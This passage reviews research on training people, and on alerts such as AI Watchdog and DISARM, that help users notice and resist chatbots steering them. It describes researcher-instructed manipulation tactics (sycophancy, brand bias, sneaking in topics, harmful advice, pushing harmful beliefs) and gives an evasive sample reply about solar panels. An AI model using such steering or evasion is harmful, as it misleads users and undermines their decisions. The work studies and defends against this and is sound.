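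The outcomes also differ. Moving a slider back towards one's original opinion after reading a warning is easy, but apologising to a friend is unpleasant, and a label that makes the chatbot seem less objective doesn't make it easier. Users might need a different kind of help to apologise, such as being asked to describe the quarrel as the friend would. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest building something similar into the assistant, by having it offer several perspectives or ask questions before it validates the user.

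### Resisting without noticing

These experiments measured whether people changed their minds, felt they were in the right or handed over imaginary money, but none measured whether people could point to a framing shift. The hotel scenario in LLMimic is a reason to doubt that people who resist have always noticed something.

A language model labelled the hotel agent's messages by persuasion strategy. The most common label was biased information, followed by appeals to scarcity. People who had played the game spent longer with this agent than the control group did, then rated it as more truthful (6.17 out of 7, against 5.31) and more persuasive. Fan and colleagues take the truthfulness ratings as a sign of discernment, because they had classed hotel recommendations as ethical persuasion. But if the agent was giving biased information, the players may have missed it. They might have resisted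 slightly more because they took their time, without seeing how the agent was steering them.

People can also think well of an AI that has just misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against the theory. Those who heard the case for it rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it did, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. A later correction undid the effect on their beliefs. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, without users having to notice anything.

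Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. A participant in the housing experiment might notice that the model never mentioned traffic, look into it, and reasonably conclude that denser housing is still a good idea. If researchers measure only belief shift, they will count this participant as someone the warning failed to protect.

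## Recognising and resisting steering during a live conversation

To find out whether people who notice steering also resist it, researchers have to measure both in the same conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did this with AI Watchdog, a program that monitors a chat and warns the user about manipulation. They compared lessons given before the chat with alerts shown when a suspect message arrives.

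### Two tasks with ten manipulative replies

The 150 American participants, 30 in each of five groups, completed two tasks with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. They planned a week in Paris over 15 exchanges, then spent 13 exchanges gathering the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. Most of the chatbot's replies were ordinary help. At five fixed points in each task, however, the researchers instructed it to use one of these tactics:

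- Sycophancy, such as a compliment on the user's taste.
- Brand bias, with two or three warm sentences about one option and a single plain sentence about the other.
- A claim to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- "Sneaking", which means bringing in a topic the user never raised as if it followed from their question.
- Harmful advice, such as putting clients' names in the presentation.

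GPT-4o worded each reply to fit the conversation, so two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 replies without knowing which were meant to be manipulative. Each found a manipulative tactic in 88% of the replies meant to contain one and 2% of the others.

After each manipulative reply, the participant chose between two named options if the tactic was brand bias, or accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion if it was another tactic.

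The control group had no help. A second group read a briefing that defined the five tactics, and a third read it and then drafted a manipulative message. The remaining two groups had no briefing, but an animated dog beside their chat barked when a separate AI classifier detected a tactic. Each alert showed the suspected tactic and a question about the reply. One group could dismiss the alert, while the other had to write a response before continuing.

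The main outcome was the flagging rate, the share of the ten manipulative replies that participants marked by clicking a flag. The second was compliance, the share of the ten decisions in which they chose what the chatbot favoured. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much manipulation there had been.

### Few flags, but less compliance

| Group | Manipulative replies flagged | Compliance | Reduction in compliance (d) |
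|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% | |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% | 0.65 |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% | 0.63 |
| Dismissable alerts | 4.3% | 53.7% | 0.95 |
| Alerts requiring a response | 0.7% | 63.0% | 0.49 |

The last column compares each group with the control group, using the published averages and standard deviations.

Of the 150 participants, 120 (80%) flagged none of the manipulative replies. People who had read the briefing flagged about one in ten on average, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .059). The groups' ratings of how much manipulation had been present did not differ significantly either.

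Compliance was 18 percentage points lower with dismissable alerts than with no help (p = .004 after correction for multiple comparisons). It was also about 12 points lower in each briefing group, but those differences narrowly missed significance (p = .073 for both). The alerts did not do significantly better than the briefings, so the experiment doesn't show that alerts are more effective.

The flagging rate probably underestimates how much people noticed. Flagging was optional and had no effect on the chat, and people in the alert groups had little reason to flag a message that the dog had just barked at. Their ratings at the end are harder to explain. People with dismissable alerts had seen about 13 of them, yet rated the presence of manipulation at 3.12, compared with 3.51 in the control group. They may have thought the alerts were mistaken, or that a compliment about their taste in hotels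 was too trivial to call manipulation.

### What 30 people per group can show

It would be easy to read these results as evidence that prebunking fails in conversations. The groups were too small for that conclusion.

When researchers compare two groups of *n* people each, their estimate of d has a standard error of about √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the real effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the usual threshold, plus 0.84 to get there 80% of the time). The smallest effect that the experiment can reliably detect is therefore

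$$d_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{15.7}{n}}$$

With 30 people per group, this gives a threshold of 0.72, several times the effect that a short technique lesson usually has on discrimination. Even the briefings' apparent effects on compliance, 0.65 and 0.63, were below it. Correcting for all ten possible comparisons among the five groups raised the threshold further.

Both briefing groups read the same text, so it is reasonable to combine them. Together, their compliance was about 12 points lower than the control group's (plausible range roughly 4 to 20 points). Combining groups after seeing the results gives weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but the data fit a useful effect better than no effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that a larger sample might settle the question either way, and that their results for flagging rule out only large effects.

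Effects that reach significance in small groups also tend to be overestimates. With 30 people per group, a difference needs a d of about 0.5 to be significant even before any correction, so a smaller real effect reaches significance only if chance inflates it. The true effect of the dismissable alerts is probably well below 0.95.

### The tactics closest to framing shifts

Sneaking is like answering a question about a used car and then moving on to extended warranties. Across all five groups, participants flagged only 6 of the 300 sneaking replies (2.0%) and accepted 68.0% of the suggestions.

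It isn't clear how much of that 68% was due to the tactic. An unrequested topic can be useful, and no group received the same suggestion with an honest introduction such as "By the way". People often follow a chatbot's advice anyway. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% did so after a single 20-minute conversation. Sneaking was also hard for the researchers to recognise. Of the eight intended examples in their sample, one researcher confirmed five and the other confirmed seven.

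Participants chose the favoured option in only 29.3% of brand-bias decisions, the lowest compliance for any tactic. The paper gives no flagging rate for brand bias, but the group averages imply about 7%. Brand bias resembles what the models did in the book-shopping study, where flat descriptions of the alternatives were among the best predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book.

One of the two brand-bias decisions was a choice between two real hotels in Paris. The chatbot favoured the one with the higher price and the lower Google rating. Half of the control group (15 of 30) chose this hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts (about 4 of 30). This is the most direct evidence so far that an alert can protect people from a framing shift, because one hotel was better on both price and rating, and participants could check this through links to both listings. But it comes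 from a single decision, with only 30 people in each group. The study also had no group that read balanced descriptions, so we don't know how many people would have chosen the worse hotel without any slant.

None of the ten manipulative replies was designed as an evasion or a one-sided summary of a document, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a briefing or an alert helps with either.

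### Why a required response may not help

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they can accept a recommendation. In one-off decisions, it has reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, for instance by having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

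The researchers had predicted that alerts requiring a written response would protect people best. Compliance in that group was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the control group or from the group that could dismiss the alerts.

Timing may be part of the reason. Someone who commits to an answer first can compare the AI's advice with it, but these participants had already read the slanted reply before they had to write. They were also interrupted about 13 times in 28 exchanges and could type anything to continue. The researchers also suggest that people who have to write about a choice may end up justifying it. The group that had to respond flagged none of the brand-bias replies and chose the favoured options more often than any other group, which fits this idea, although nobody tested whether that difference was more than chance.

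### Explaining the tactics and revealing the aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a much larger experiment, with 488 Americans. Each chose a question they might ask a chatbot about a subject such as data privacy or overwork, then exchanged seven to ten messages with an AI agent that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

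About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that exposed the agent's tactics. After the agent's third reply, they saw a notice that the agent could be manipulative, along with the type of pressure in its latest message. From then on, each manipulative reply carried a small tag reading "emotional", "cognitive" or "social". Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting the user, and the hidden incentive it might serve. Users could also open a summary of the agent's behaviour across the conversation.

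Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's position on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less (d = 0.50). Confidence in their beliefs rose by about the same amount in both groups.

The 12-point difference is more informative than the 78%. The researchers offered each person the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, so some drift back towards the middle is likely even without persuasion, as in the political experiments. If this drift accounted for 3 of the 15 points, DISARM eliminated nearly all of the persuasion.

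The experiment can't show which part of DISARM was responsible, because everyone in the treated group received all of it. Explaining a tactic and revealing an aim are different kinds of help. Suppose an assistant is steering someone towards risky investments and writes that most people their age have already started. Explaining the tactic would show the user that this is social pressure and not a reason to invest, but they would still have to decide what to do with their savings. Revealing the aim would tell them that the assistant is steering them towards more risk, and they could then take less risk without understanding any of its replies.

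Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether revealing the aim helps. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, naming the side the model would argue for added almost nothing to a general warning, but participants could easily see this for themselves. DISARM's agent concealed its aim, so revealing it may have mattered more. In the book-shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels revealed the aim but barely changed what people chose. Those labels didn't explain how the assistant's descriptions worked, whereas DISARM highlighted the phrases that applied pressure. This is a reason to think that DISARM's explanations helped, though choosing a book is not very comparable to rating a belief. A participant in DISARM's pilot interviews also found the tags useful for naming a vague suspicion, saying that the agent seemed to be "trying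 to push me, but I didn't know how".

To separate the two, researchers could give one group only the explanations, another only the aim, a third both and a fourth neither. The answer matters for everyday framing shifts because many have no hidden aim. When an assistant accidentally leaves the rust out of a summary, an alert has no motive to reveal and can only explain what is wrong with the summary.

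### How users pushed back

The DISARM team sorted all 1,927 messages from the treated group into 16 kinds of response, which they grouped into five categories. A message could belong to more than one.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
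| Tried to change how the agent replied | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" |
| Reacted emotionally | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenged the agent's motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

The team concludes that people mostly went along with the agent even after the manipulation became visible. But the notice appeared only after the third exchange, and people sent about eight messages each, so more than a third of these messages came before they saw it. The team also didn't sort the control group's messages, so it's unclear whether DISARM changed how people replied.

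Users rarely asked for what they would need to detect a one-sided selection. They requested another perspective or a more balanced view in only 5.5% of messages, and sources or proof in 1.1%. They asked for something more specific more often, in 11.8% of messages. These requests can expose an evasion, because an assistant that keeps giving general advice must then either answer or visibly fail to.

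People who more often carried on without resisting moved further towards the agent's position (r = 0.28). Those who more often argued with the content or reacted emotionally moved less. Challenging the agent's motives was not clearly related to the direction in which people moved. These are correlations, and people who already disagreed with the agent had more reason to argue. The researchers had also instructed the agent to back off when someone resisted, so people who pushed back may have faced less pressure afterwards. This instruction could also have increased DISARM's main effect, because an agent that tried harder when resisted might have persuaded more of the people who saw the disclosures.

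### Why noticing and resisting come apart

An earlier experiment showed that people can notice steering and still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant subtly promoted one of two products. Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed the assistant trying to influence them, though some may have said so only because the researchers asked. Overall, about 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. The effect was weaker but still significant among those who noticed.

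This is partly because noticing a slant doesn't tell people what an unslanted answer would look like. A shopper who realises the assistant is overselling one book still doesn't know whether the dull-sounding one is better. The alerts seemed to help most with choosing a hotel, where people could open two listings and compare the ratings. If that pattern holds, an alert will be most useful when it comes with a quick way to check.

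People may also notice the steering and reasonably decide that they like the product anyway. But some of the book shoppers seem not to have understood the labels. When Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell about as much in the labelled group as in the persuaded groups that had seen no labels. If the labels had already told shoppers all they needed to know, fewer people in the labelled group should have changed their minds.

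Users can also resist steering without noticing it. When AI Watchdog's barking dog interrupts the conversation, a user may pause and open the hotel listing without ever thinking about brand bias. Less helpfully, they may reject the chatbot's suggestion just because the dog barked. AI Watchdog's compliance rate can't distinguish these two responses, because it counts only decisions made after a manipulative reply. Participants also made choices after ordinary replies, and if people with alerts had declined those suggestions more often too, the alerts would have made them more reluctant in general, not better at judging. A test made up entirely of fake headlines has the same flaw.

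People who are good at noticing steering may not be better at resisting it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants who did better on a test of telling real news from fake flagged slightly more manipulative replies (r = 0.19), but they complied about as much as everyone else (r = −0.07). People who trusted AI more complied more often (r = 0.22) and reported less manipulation (r = −0.33). The researchers measured trust after the chat, however, so a pleasant conversation could have raised both trust and compliance.

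### The cost of false alerts

Among people who could dismiss the alerts, AI Watchdog's classifier missed an average of 1.3 of the ten manipulative replies and gave 4.1 alerts on the other 18 replies. Nearly a third of its alerts were therefore false, or at least didn't match a tactic the researchers had planned.

In everyday use, a much higher proportion of alerts would be false. If 1 answer in 20 were manipulative, the classifier would give about 44 correct alerts and 215 false ones per 1,000 answers at the same error rates, so about one alert in six would be right. Some users would probably learn to ignore the dog's alerts, as people do with other frequent warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of a wearable fact-checker whose errors led people away from accurate information.

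DISARM avoided this problem by having the agent plan which tactic and incentive it would use before each reply, then displaying that plan to the user. A product that monitors someone else's assistant couldn't do this. The researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two of them agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect), and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11). DISARM's 12-point benefit is therefore what users might get from a monitor with almost perfect information.

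Framing shifts may be even harder to detect automatically. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) tested whether DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models could recognise and undo changes in news framing that left the facts the same. All three recognised loaded wording more easily than other kinds of framing, and strong framing more easily than weak framing. They were worst at undoing changes in prominence, which depend on where facts appear. An alert system built on such models would be most likely to flag an emotive reply that correctly warns someone off ibuprofen, and might miss a calm reply that leaves out their other medicine.

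People who saw DISARM's accurate disclosures rated the agent as less ethical, reliable and capable, which was fair in this case. But they also lost some trust in AI assistants in general. After the researchers had told everyone what the agent was doing, the DISARM group's belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7, compared with a drop from 4.60 to 4.54 in the control group. Nobody used DISARM with an honest assistant, so it's unclear whether the interface would also make people resist good advice.

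A monitor also has to read every message, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They recommend running the classifier on the user's device and having outsiders audit it, since whoever controls the alerts could also use them to steer people.

### When the alert is gone

People can use a lesson they remember anywhere, but an alert protects them only in the browser or app that has it. Neither the AI Watchdog study nor the DISARM study retested people without the alerts, so we don't know whether users learned anything from them. An alert that explains a tactic right after users encounter it resembles a practice question with feedback, so they might have learned to spot the tactics, but they might equally have learned to wait for the alerts.

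The nearest evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which found that people became worse over four weeks at judging news without an AI's help. The AI raised the 67 participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while it was helping. Straight afterwards, they judged new items alone. Their accuracy on these items was 15.3 points lower in the last of the three sessions than in the first, almost entirely because they recognised fewer of the fakes.

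This looks like dependence, but other figures from the study make it less certain. At the start of each session, before the AI had helped, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and that drop was not statistically significant. People may have been tired or less attentive right after using the AI, rather than having lost a skill permanently. Rani and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline.

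In their transcripts, people whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before receiving any help (r = 0.46), while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (r = −0.31). These correlations are exploratory, and the AI may have asked better questions of people who already knew more. But they are a reason to test alerts worded as questions ("Does this answer your question?") against alerts worded as statements ("This is an evasion").

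### What nobody has tested yet

No published experiment appears to have taught people to spot framing shifts or evasions in an assistant's answers and then tested whether they could do it. AI Watchdog comes closest, because its briefing covered sneaking and brand bias and participants could flag both during a real exchange. However, its flagging rate counts only manipulative replies, so it can't distinguish skill at spotting manipulation from a general tendency to be suspicious.

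*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a longer lesson but never asked people to identify a tactic. It asked them to explain their decisions, and most gave practical or personal reasons, such as a hotel's price. Among people who refused to pay the agent that had no cause, those who had played the game mentioned the agent's behaviour, such as its repetition, more often than the control group did. This hints that the lesson made some of them pay more attention to how the agent argued, at least when it argued badly.

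Komissarov argues that users can't learn to recognise an assistant's failures from a description alone and need to experience them. This is plausible, but the AI Watchdog experiment gives it little support so far, since people who wrote a manipulative message did about as well as those who only read the briefing. Neither group practised on realistic answers or found out which ones they had misjudged.

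## Designing training and a test for reframing and evasion

Researchers have tested some parts of a lesson in which people would practise on realistic replies and learn which ones they misjudged. The five-step lesson and the trial described here are proposals based on those results.

### A lesson in five steps

| What the learner does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the original question in view | Tested on debate audiences, who noticed more dodges when the question stayed on the screen |
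| 2. Underline the words that answer it | Partly tested. Debate audiences noticed more dodges when they had to judge relevance, but nobody has tested underlining |
| 3. List what the reply added or dropped | Proposal |
| 4. Restate the answer in the opposite frame | Proposal |
| 5. Ask the assistant the original question again | Proposal, with weak evidence from one experiment |

The evidence for asking again comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Users who more often tried to change how the agent replied, for instance by asking for specifics or other options, moved slightly less towards its position (r = −0.13). The link disappeared when the researchers used a rank-based correlation, and they hadn't assigned anyone to reply this way.

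The same project offers a practical reason to have learners mark the reply itself. Hardly any of the 12 people interviewed about a prototype they had tried used its side panel, which listed every tactic so far, and people found it overwhelming. They preferred short tags and highlighting in the message they were already reading. But DISARM's software did the highlighting, whereas learners would do it themselves in this lesson, so DISARM's results don't show that having learners underline text works.

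Three other parts of the lesson have some support from other settings. The lesson would open with a short warning that a reply can mislead without containing anything false. Practice would include sound replies, with feedback on each answer, because players of *Bad News* became less suspicious when they also did exercises with feedback. Learners would also read a reminder, adapted from the one Guo and colleagues tested, that a mismatch between question and reply is a reason to check but doesn't prove the reply wrong. A booster about ten days later could repeat the steps with a new example.

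### The steps applied to one reply

Suppose a homeowner pastes a quote for solar panels into an assistant. The panels cost £7,000, should save £560 a year and should last 25 years. After about 12 years they will need a new inverter, the device that makes their current usable in the house, for £900. The homeowner asks, "Will these panels pay for themselves within ten years?" The assistant replies:

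> Solar is a great fit for your home! At £560 a year, your panels should save you £14,000 over their 25-year life, twice what they cost. They have no moving parts, so they need very little maintenance. Many homeowners add a battery so they can use their own electricity in the evening. Shall I compare three that would suit your system?

The learner copies the question above the reply to keep it in view. The question requires a yes or no answer and sets a limit of ten years.

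The learner is asked to underline the answer, but the reply contains no yes or no. The closest is "£560 a year", which the learner could use to work out the answer.

**The learner lists what changed.** The reply added the 25-year total, the remark about maintenance, and the battery. It dropped the ten-year limit, which is in the question, and the £900 inverter, which the learner can find only by going back to the quote.

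A reader can **restate the reply in the opposite frame**. The reply describes what the homeowner gains over 25 years, but after ten years the savings come to £5,600, still £1,400 less than the panels cost. The savings cover the cost after twelve and a half years, or about fourteen with the new inverter.

The learner then asks again, "Will they pay for themselves within ten years, yes or no? Which costs in the quote have you left out?" A good reply would say no, give the payback time as fourteen years and mention the cost of the inverter. If the assistant returns to the 25-year total instead, the learner can easily see the evasion.

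The feedback should add that the panels may still be worth buying. Over 25 years they would save £6,100 more than they cost, even with the new inverter. A learner who concludes that solar panels are a bad deal has also made a mistake, because the reply's only fault was that it didn't answer the question.

All five steps take a few minutes, which is too long for most questions. The first two take seconds and would be enough for a recipe or a film recommendation. They won't catch a one-sided selection that does answer the question, so a user who is about to spend £7,000 should do the rest.

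### When a reply should change the question

Suppose someone asks, "Which antibiotic should I ask my doctor to prescribe for this cold?" The assistant replies that no antibiotic will help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. It suggests rest and fluids, and lists symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor.

The learner should accept this reply. The question rested on a mistake, and the reply openly identifies it and gives a reason the learner can look up. No better answer to the original question exists. A learner who applies the steps mechanically will reject the reply because it names no antibiotic, drops the request and adds advice about rest.

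A harder practice item would be a reply to the solar question that begins, "Ten years is the wrong way to look at it, because panels last 25." This reply also changes the question openly, and its reason is true. But the homeowner hadn't made a mistake. They might plan to move in ten years, which would make the 25-year total of little use to them. The assistant could reasonably have said no and then mentioned the longer period. Learners could use the rule that a reply may correct a fact in the question but should not replace the user's purpose.

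Nobody has tested whether people can learn to tell useful reframing from evasion in a few minutes. But without examples of useful reframing, a lesson on checking whether a reply answers the original question could teach people to reject some of the most useful replies an assistant gives.

### Delivering the lesson through a chatbot

An AI could also run the practice. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, had people debate a chatbot that put forward misconceptions and pressed them to find evidence against each one. They analysed data from 61 people after excluding four who failed an attention check.

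Everyone completed four short lessons on different beliefs, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. For one belief they debated the chatbot, for another they read an essay supporting it, for a third they wrote their own answers to the misconceptions, and for the fourth they had no preparation. They then immediately read an essay attacking the belief. They rated their certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale before the preparation, after it and after the attack.

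| Preparation | Drop in certainty during the attack | Drop from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Reading | 1.80 | 0.54 |
| Writing | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Debating the chatbot | 0.50 | 1.35 |

The chatbot looks best in the middle column. It did significantly better than no preparation (p = .001), but not significantly better than reading (p = .07) or writing (p = .08), and the overall test across the four conditions was not significant. From start to finish, people who had only read the essay lost the least certainty.

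The two columns differ partly because Szabó and colleagues removed outlying scores before the analysis. This is risky in a study of protection, since the outliers may include people whose certainty fell sharply because the lesson failed to protect them. In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation was only 0.32 points, with a standard error of 0.38. The experiment shows that people will practise with a chatbot, and some enjoyed it, but it does not show that they learn more from it than from a page of text.

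The much larger ElectionBot study, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), compared a chatbot with text. It used GPT-4o to prepare 5,432 registered American voters for rumours about the 2024 election. Some read short articles and others discussed the same material with a chatbot. The control groups read or talked about neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted rumours about either voter fraud or errors in voter rolls.

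The preparation lowered agreement with these rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. About a week or two later, after the election, 4,385 people (81%) returned for the second wave, and the reduction was 0.20 points. Agreement with rumours from the topic they had not prepared for fell by more, 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. This apparent transfer doesn't show that people learned to recognise a technique, because the chatbot also drew on general facts about election security, which bear on both topics.

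Linegar and colleagues conclude that the cheaper articles reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot did. However, they assigned only about one person in ten to the articles, 624 against 4,808 for the chatbot. By a rough calculation from the published standard error, the study could reliably detect a difference between the formats only if it was nearly half a point or more, which is larger than the preparation's whole effect. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderately better format.

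Another practical problem was that 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers left out these people and those who had barely opened the articles, the immediate effect rose to 0.46 points. This comparison is less reliable because people in the prebunking group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to abandon the chatbot.

Both projects taught people to defend particular beliefs, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether training helps people spot framing shifts. A web page with practice replies and feedback would be a sensible first version of the five-step lesson because it is cheap and easy to keep identical for everyone. A chatbot tutor could come later if it did better than the web page in a direct comparison.

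### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Komissarov proposes a more ambitious course in which students learn by running into an assistant's failures themselves. The most basic of its eight goals is trust calibration, which means deciding for each output whether to accept it, verify it or consult a human expert. Students are supposed to start out enthusiastic, become disillusioned when the AI fails, and end up trusting it for some tasks and not for others.

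The evidence comes from an online programming course that 57 students took in autumn 2025, with Anthropic's Claude as a spoken co-teacher. The course had no control group and no validated measure of trust before and after, and the proposal presents it as an illustration. One of the two students the proposal describes accepted an AI's design for an entire program, and the program then failed during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure without the AI, using it only for individual functions.

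The other student asked for feedback on a statistical method. The AI praised it at length and missed a basic error that a classmate saw at once. From then on, the student asked "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking whether it was good. This closely resembles the last step of the question-checking lesson, and it's encouraging that the student came up with it unprompted. But we don't know how many of the other 55 changed their habits.

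McGuire's results support showing people realistic failures and explaining them, but they don't show that people have to be fooled first. Komissarov argues that telling students about AI failures is like giving people supportive reasons, the defence that protected them least in McGuire's work. The comparison is imperfect because McGuire's more effective defence also consisted of reading.

Still, a lesson can include a mild version of the experience. Learners could answer the solar question from the assistant's reply before they hear about the five steps, and then find out whether they were right. Making the mistake on a practice question would be gentler than making it during a live demonstration in front of the class.

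The proposal also lists the requirements for a proper test: random assignment, comparison with both plain instruction and no instruction, a validated measure of trust calibration, a delayed check on what people actually do, and a test of transfer to other kinds of distortion. A trial of the question-checking lesson can meet most of them.

### The groups and the answers

The trial would randomly assign people to five groups:

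| Group | Before the chat | During the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No training | An unrelated lesson | No help |
| Warning only | A few sentences saying that the assistant may select information to steer them, then the unrelated lesson | No help |
| Technique lesson | Names and examples of framing shifts, with practice and feedback | No help |
| Question-checking lesson | The five steps, with the same practice items and amount of feedback | No help |
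| Lesson plus alerts | The question-checking lesson | Alerts that ask, "Does this answer your question?" |

All the lessons should be the same length. The two full lessons use the same practice items, so a difference in their results would come from what people learned to do with a reply. The alerts should be wrong as often as a real detector's, because perfect alerts would show only what users might gain from a detector that doesn't exist. The alerts should stop in the last part of the chat, to test whether people keep checking without them.

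People would first chat with a live assistant and then judge whether each of a set of written answers is slanted. If they judged the answers first, they would know to look for slant in the chat.

The written answers would come in matched pairs, with one version that answers the question fairly and one that shifts the frame or evades. Both versions reply to the same question from the same source, in the same tone and at similar length, and neither contains a false sentence. Each person sees only one version of any pair. A test of 32 answers could contain eight shifted ones and 24 sound ones. Four of the sound ones should correct a mistaken premise, so that someone who flags every reply that changes the question would get those four wrong.

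The shifted answers would use four techniques: one-sided selection, an added topic, a substituted question and a reply too general to be useful. Half of each lesson group would practise on the first two and the rest on the other two, but everyone would take the test on all four. Each technique would then be new to some learners and familiar to others, so high scores on an easy technique would not be mistaken for good transfer.

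For the live part, researchers could adapt the AI Watchdog chat built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. It already includes choices after ordinary replies, so being given a choice doesn't signal that manipulation has just occurred.

The main addition would be an honest assistant, which the AI Watchdog and DISARM studies lacked. Each participant would do one task with an assistant that shifts the frame at set points and another with one that answers honestly, in random order and without knowing which is which. This would show whether a lesson or an alert also makes people less willing to take good advice.

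Half of each group would take the tests straight after the lesson, and the other half a month later. Using different people prevents an early test from acting as a booster. It is also fairer to participants, because researchers can tell them which replies were slanted as soon as they finish, without giving away the later test, so nobody spends a month believing something the assistant steered them towards.

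### What would count as success

The written answers give discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) separately for familiar and new techniques. The chats give two more outcomes. The steering effect covers how far people's beliefs shift towards the slanted assistant's position and the share of its suggestions they accept. Use of good advice is the share of the honest assistant's sound recommendations that people follow.

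| Verdict | d′ | c | Steering effect | Use of good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises, including for new techniques | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Mere suspicion | Little change | Falls (people flag more) | Falls | Falls |
| Recognition without resistance | Rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Resistance without recognition | Little change | Little change | Falls | Little change |
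| Failure | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

If a trial measured only the steering effect, researchers could not tell whether the training had worked or had merely made people suspicious. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports something close to mere suspicion in experiments with 1,223 people. An inoculation that targeted AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. This is arguably worse than the pattern in the table, since people became more distrustful and gained no clear protection.

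If the aim is to protect decisions, training fails when people recognise reframing or evasion but are still swayed by it, although a teacher of critical reading might be content with recognition alone. Training that helped people resist these tactics without recognising them would still be useful, and the alerts in the AI Watchdog experiment may have worked this way. In DISARM, the disclosures lowered ratings of how ethical the agent was (d = 0.85) more than they lowered people's intention to act on its advice (d = 0.52). A questionnaire about the assistant would therefore make a lesson look more protective than it is.

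"Little change" needs to be defined in advance, because a small trial will often find no significant change even when there was one. Guo and colleagues decided beforehand to treat a difference of less than 0.3 standard deviations in belief in true claims as not meaningful. That margin is too wide for this trial, since a lesson could stay within it and still do more harm than the good anyone expects from it. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, about 310 people per group would give an 80% chance of showing that a harmless lesson stays within the margin.

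Researchers should also choose one main outcome before they see the data. Guo's full briefing had no significant effect on average discernment. But given one true and one false claim picked at random, people who had read it found the true one more believable 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people with no briefing (p = .047). A researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could report either a success or a null result. For the question-checking lesson, the natural main outcome is d′ on new techniques, compared with no training.

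### How many people the trial needs

The number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the power formula used for the AI Watchdog experiment gives these figures:

| Smallest effect (d) | People per group | Five groups, tested at once | With separate groups after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 315 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 0.15 | 698 | 3,490 | 6,980 |

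Planning for an effect size of 0.5 would be a mistake. DISARM achieved an effect that large on belief shift, but with accurate alerts during the conversation. Short technique lessons have improved discrimination by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2, so 392 people per group is close to the minimum. The comparison between the two full lessons probably needs 698 per group, because two working lessons are likely to differ less from each other than from no lesson.

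Testing more than one comparison requires even more participants. If the researchers name two main comparisons and correct for testing both, they need about 475 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2.

Researchers also have to recruit enough people to allow for dropout. In ElectionBot, 81% of participants returned for the second wave, but only about 40% completed a month-long video experiment by Maertens and colleagues. To have 392 people left in a group after a month, researchers would have to start with about 484 at the higher rate and 980 at the lower one. They should also check whether more people drop out of the longer lessons, as happened in Guo's experiment.

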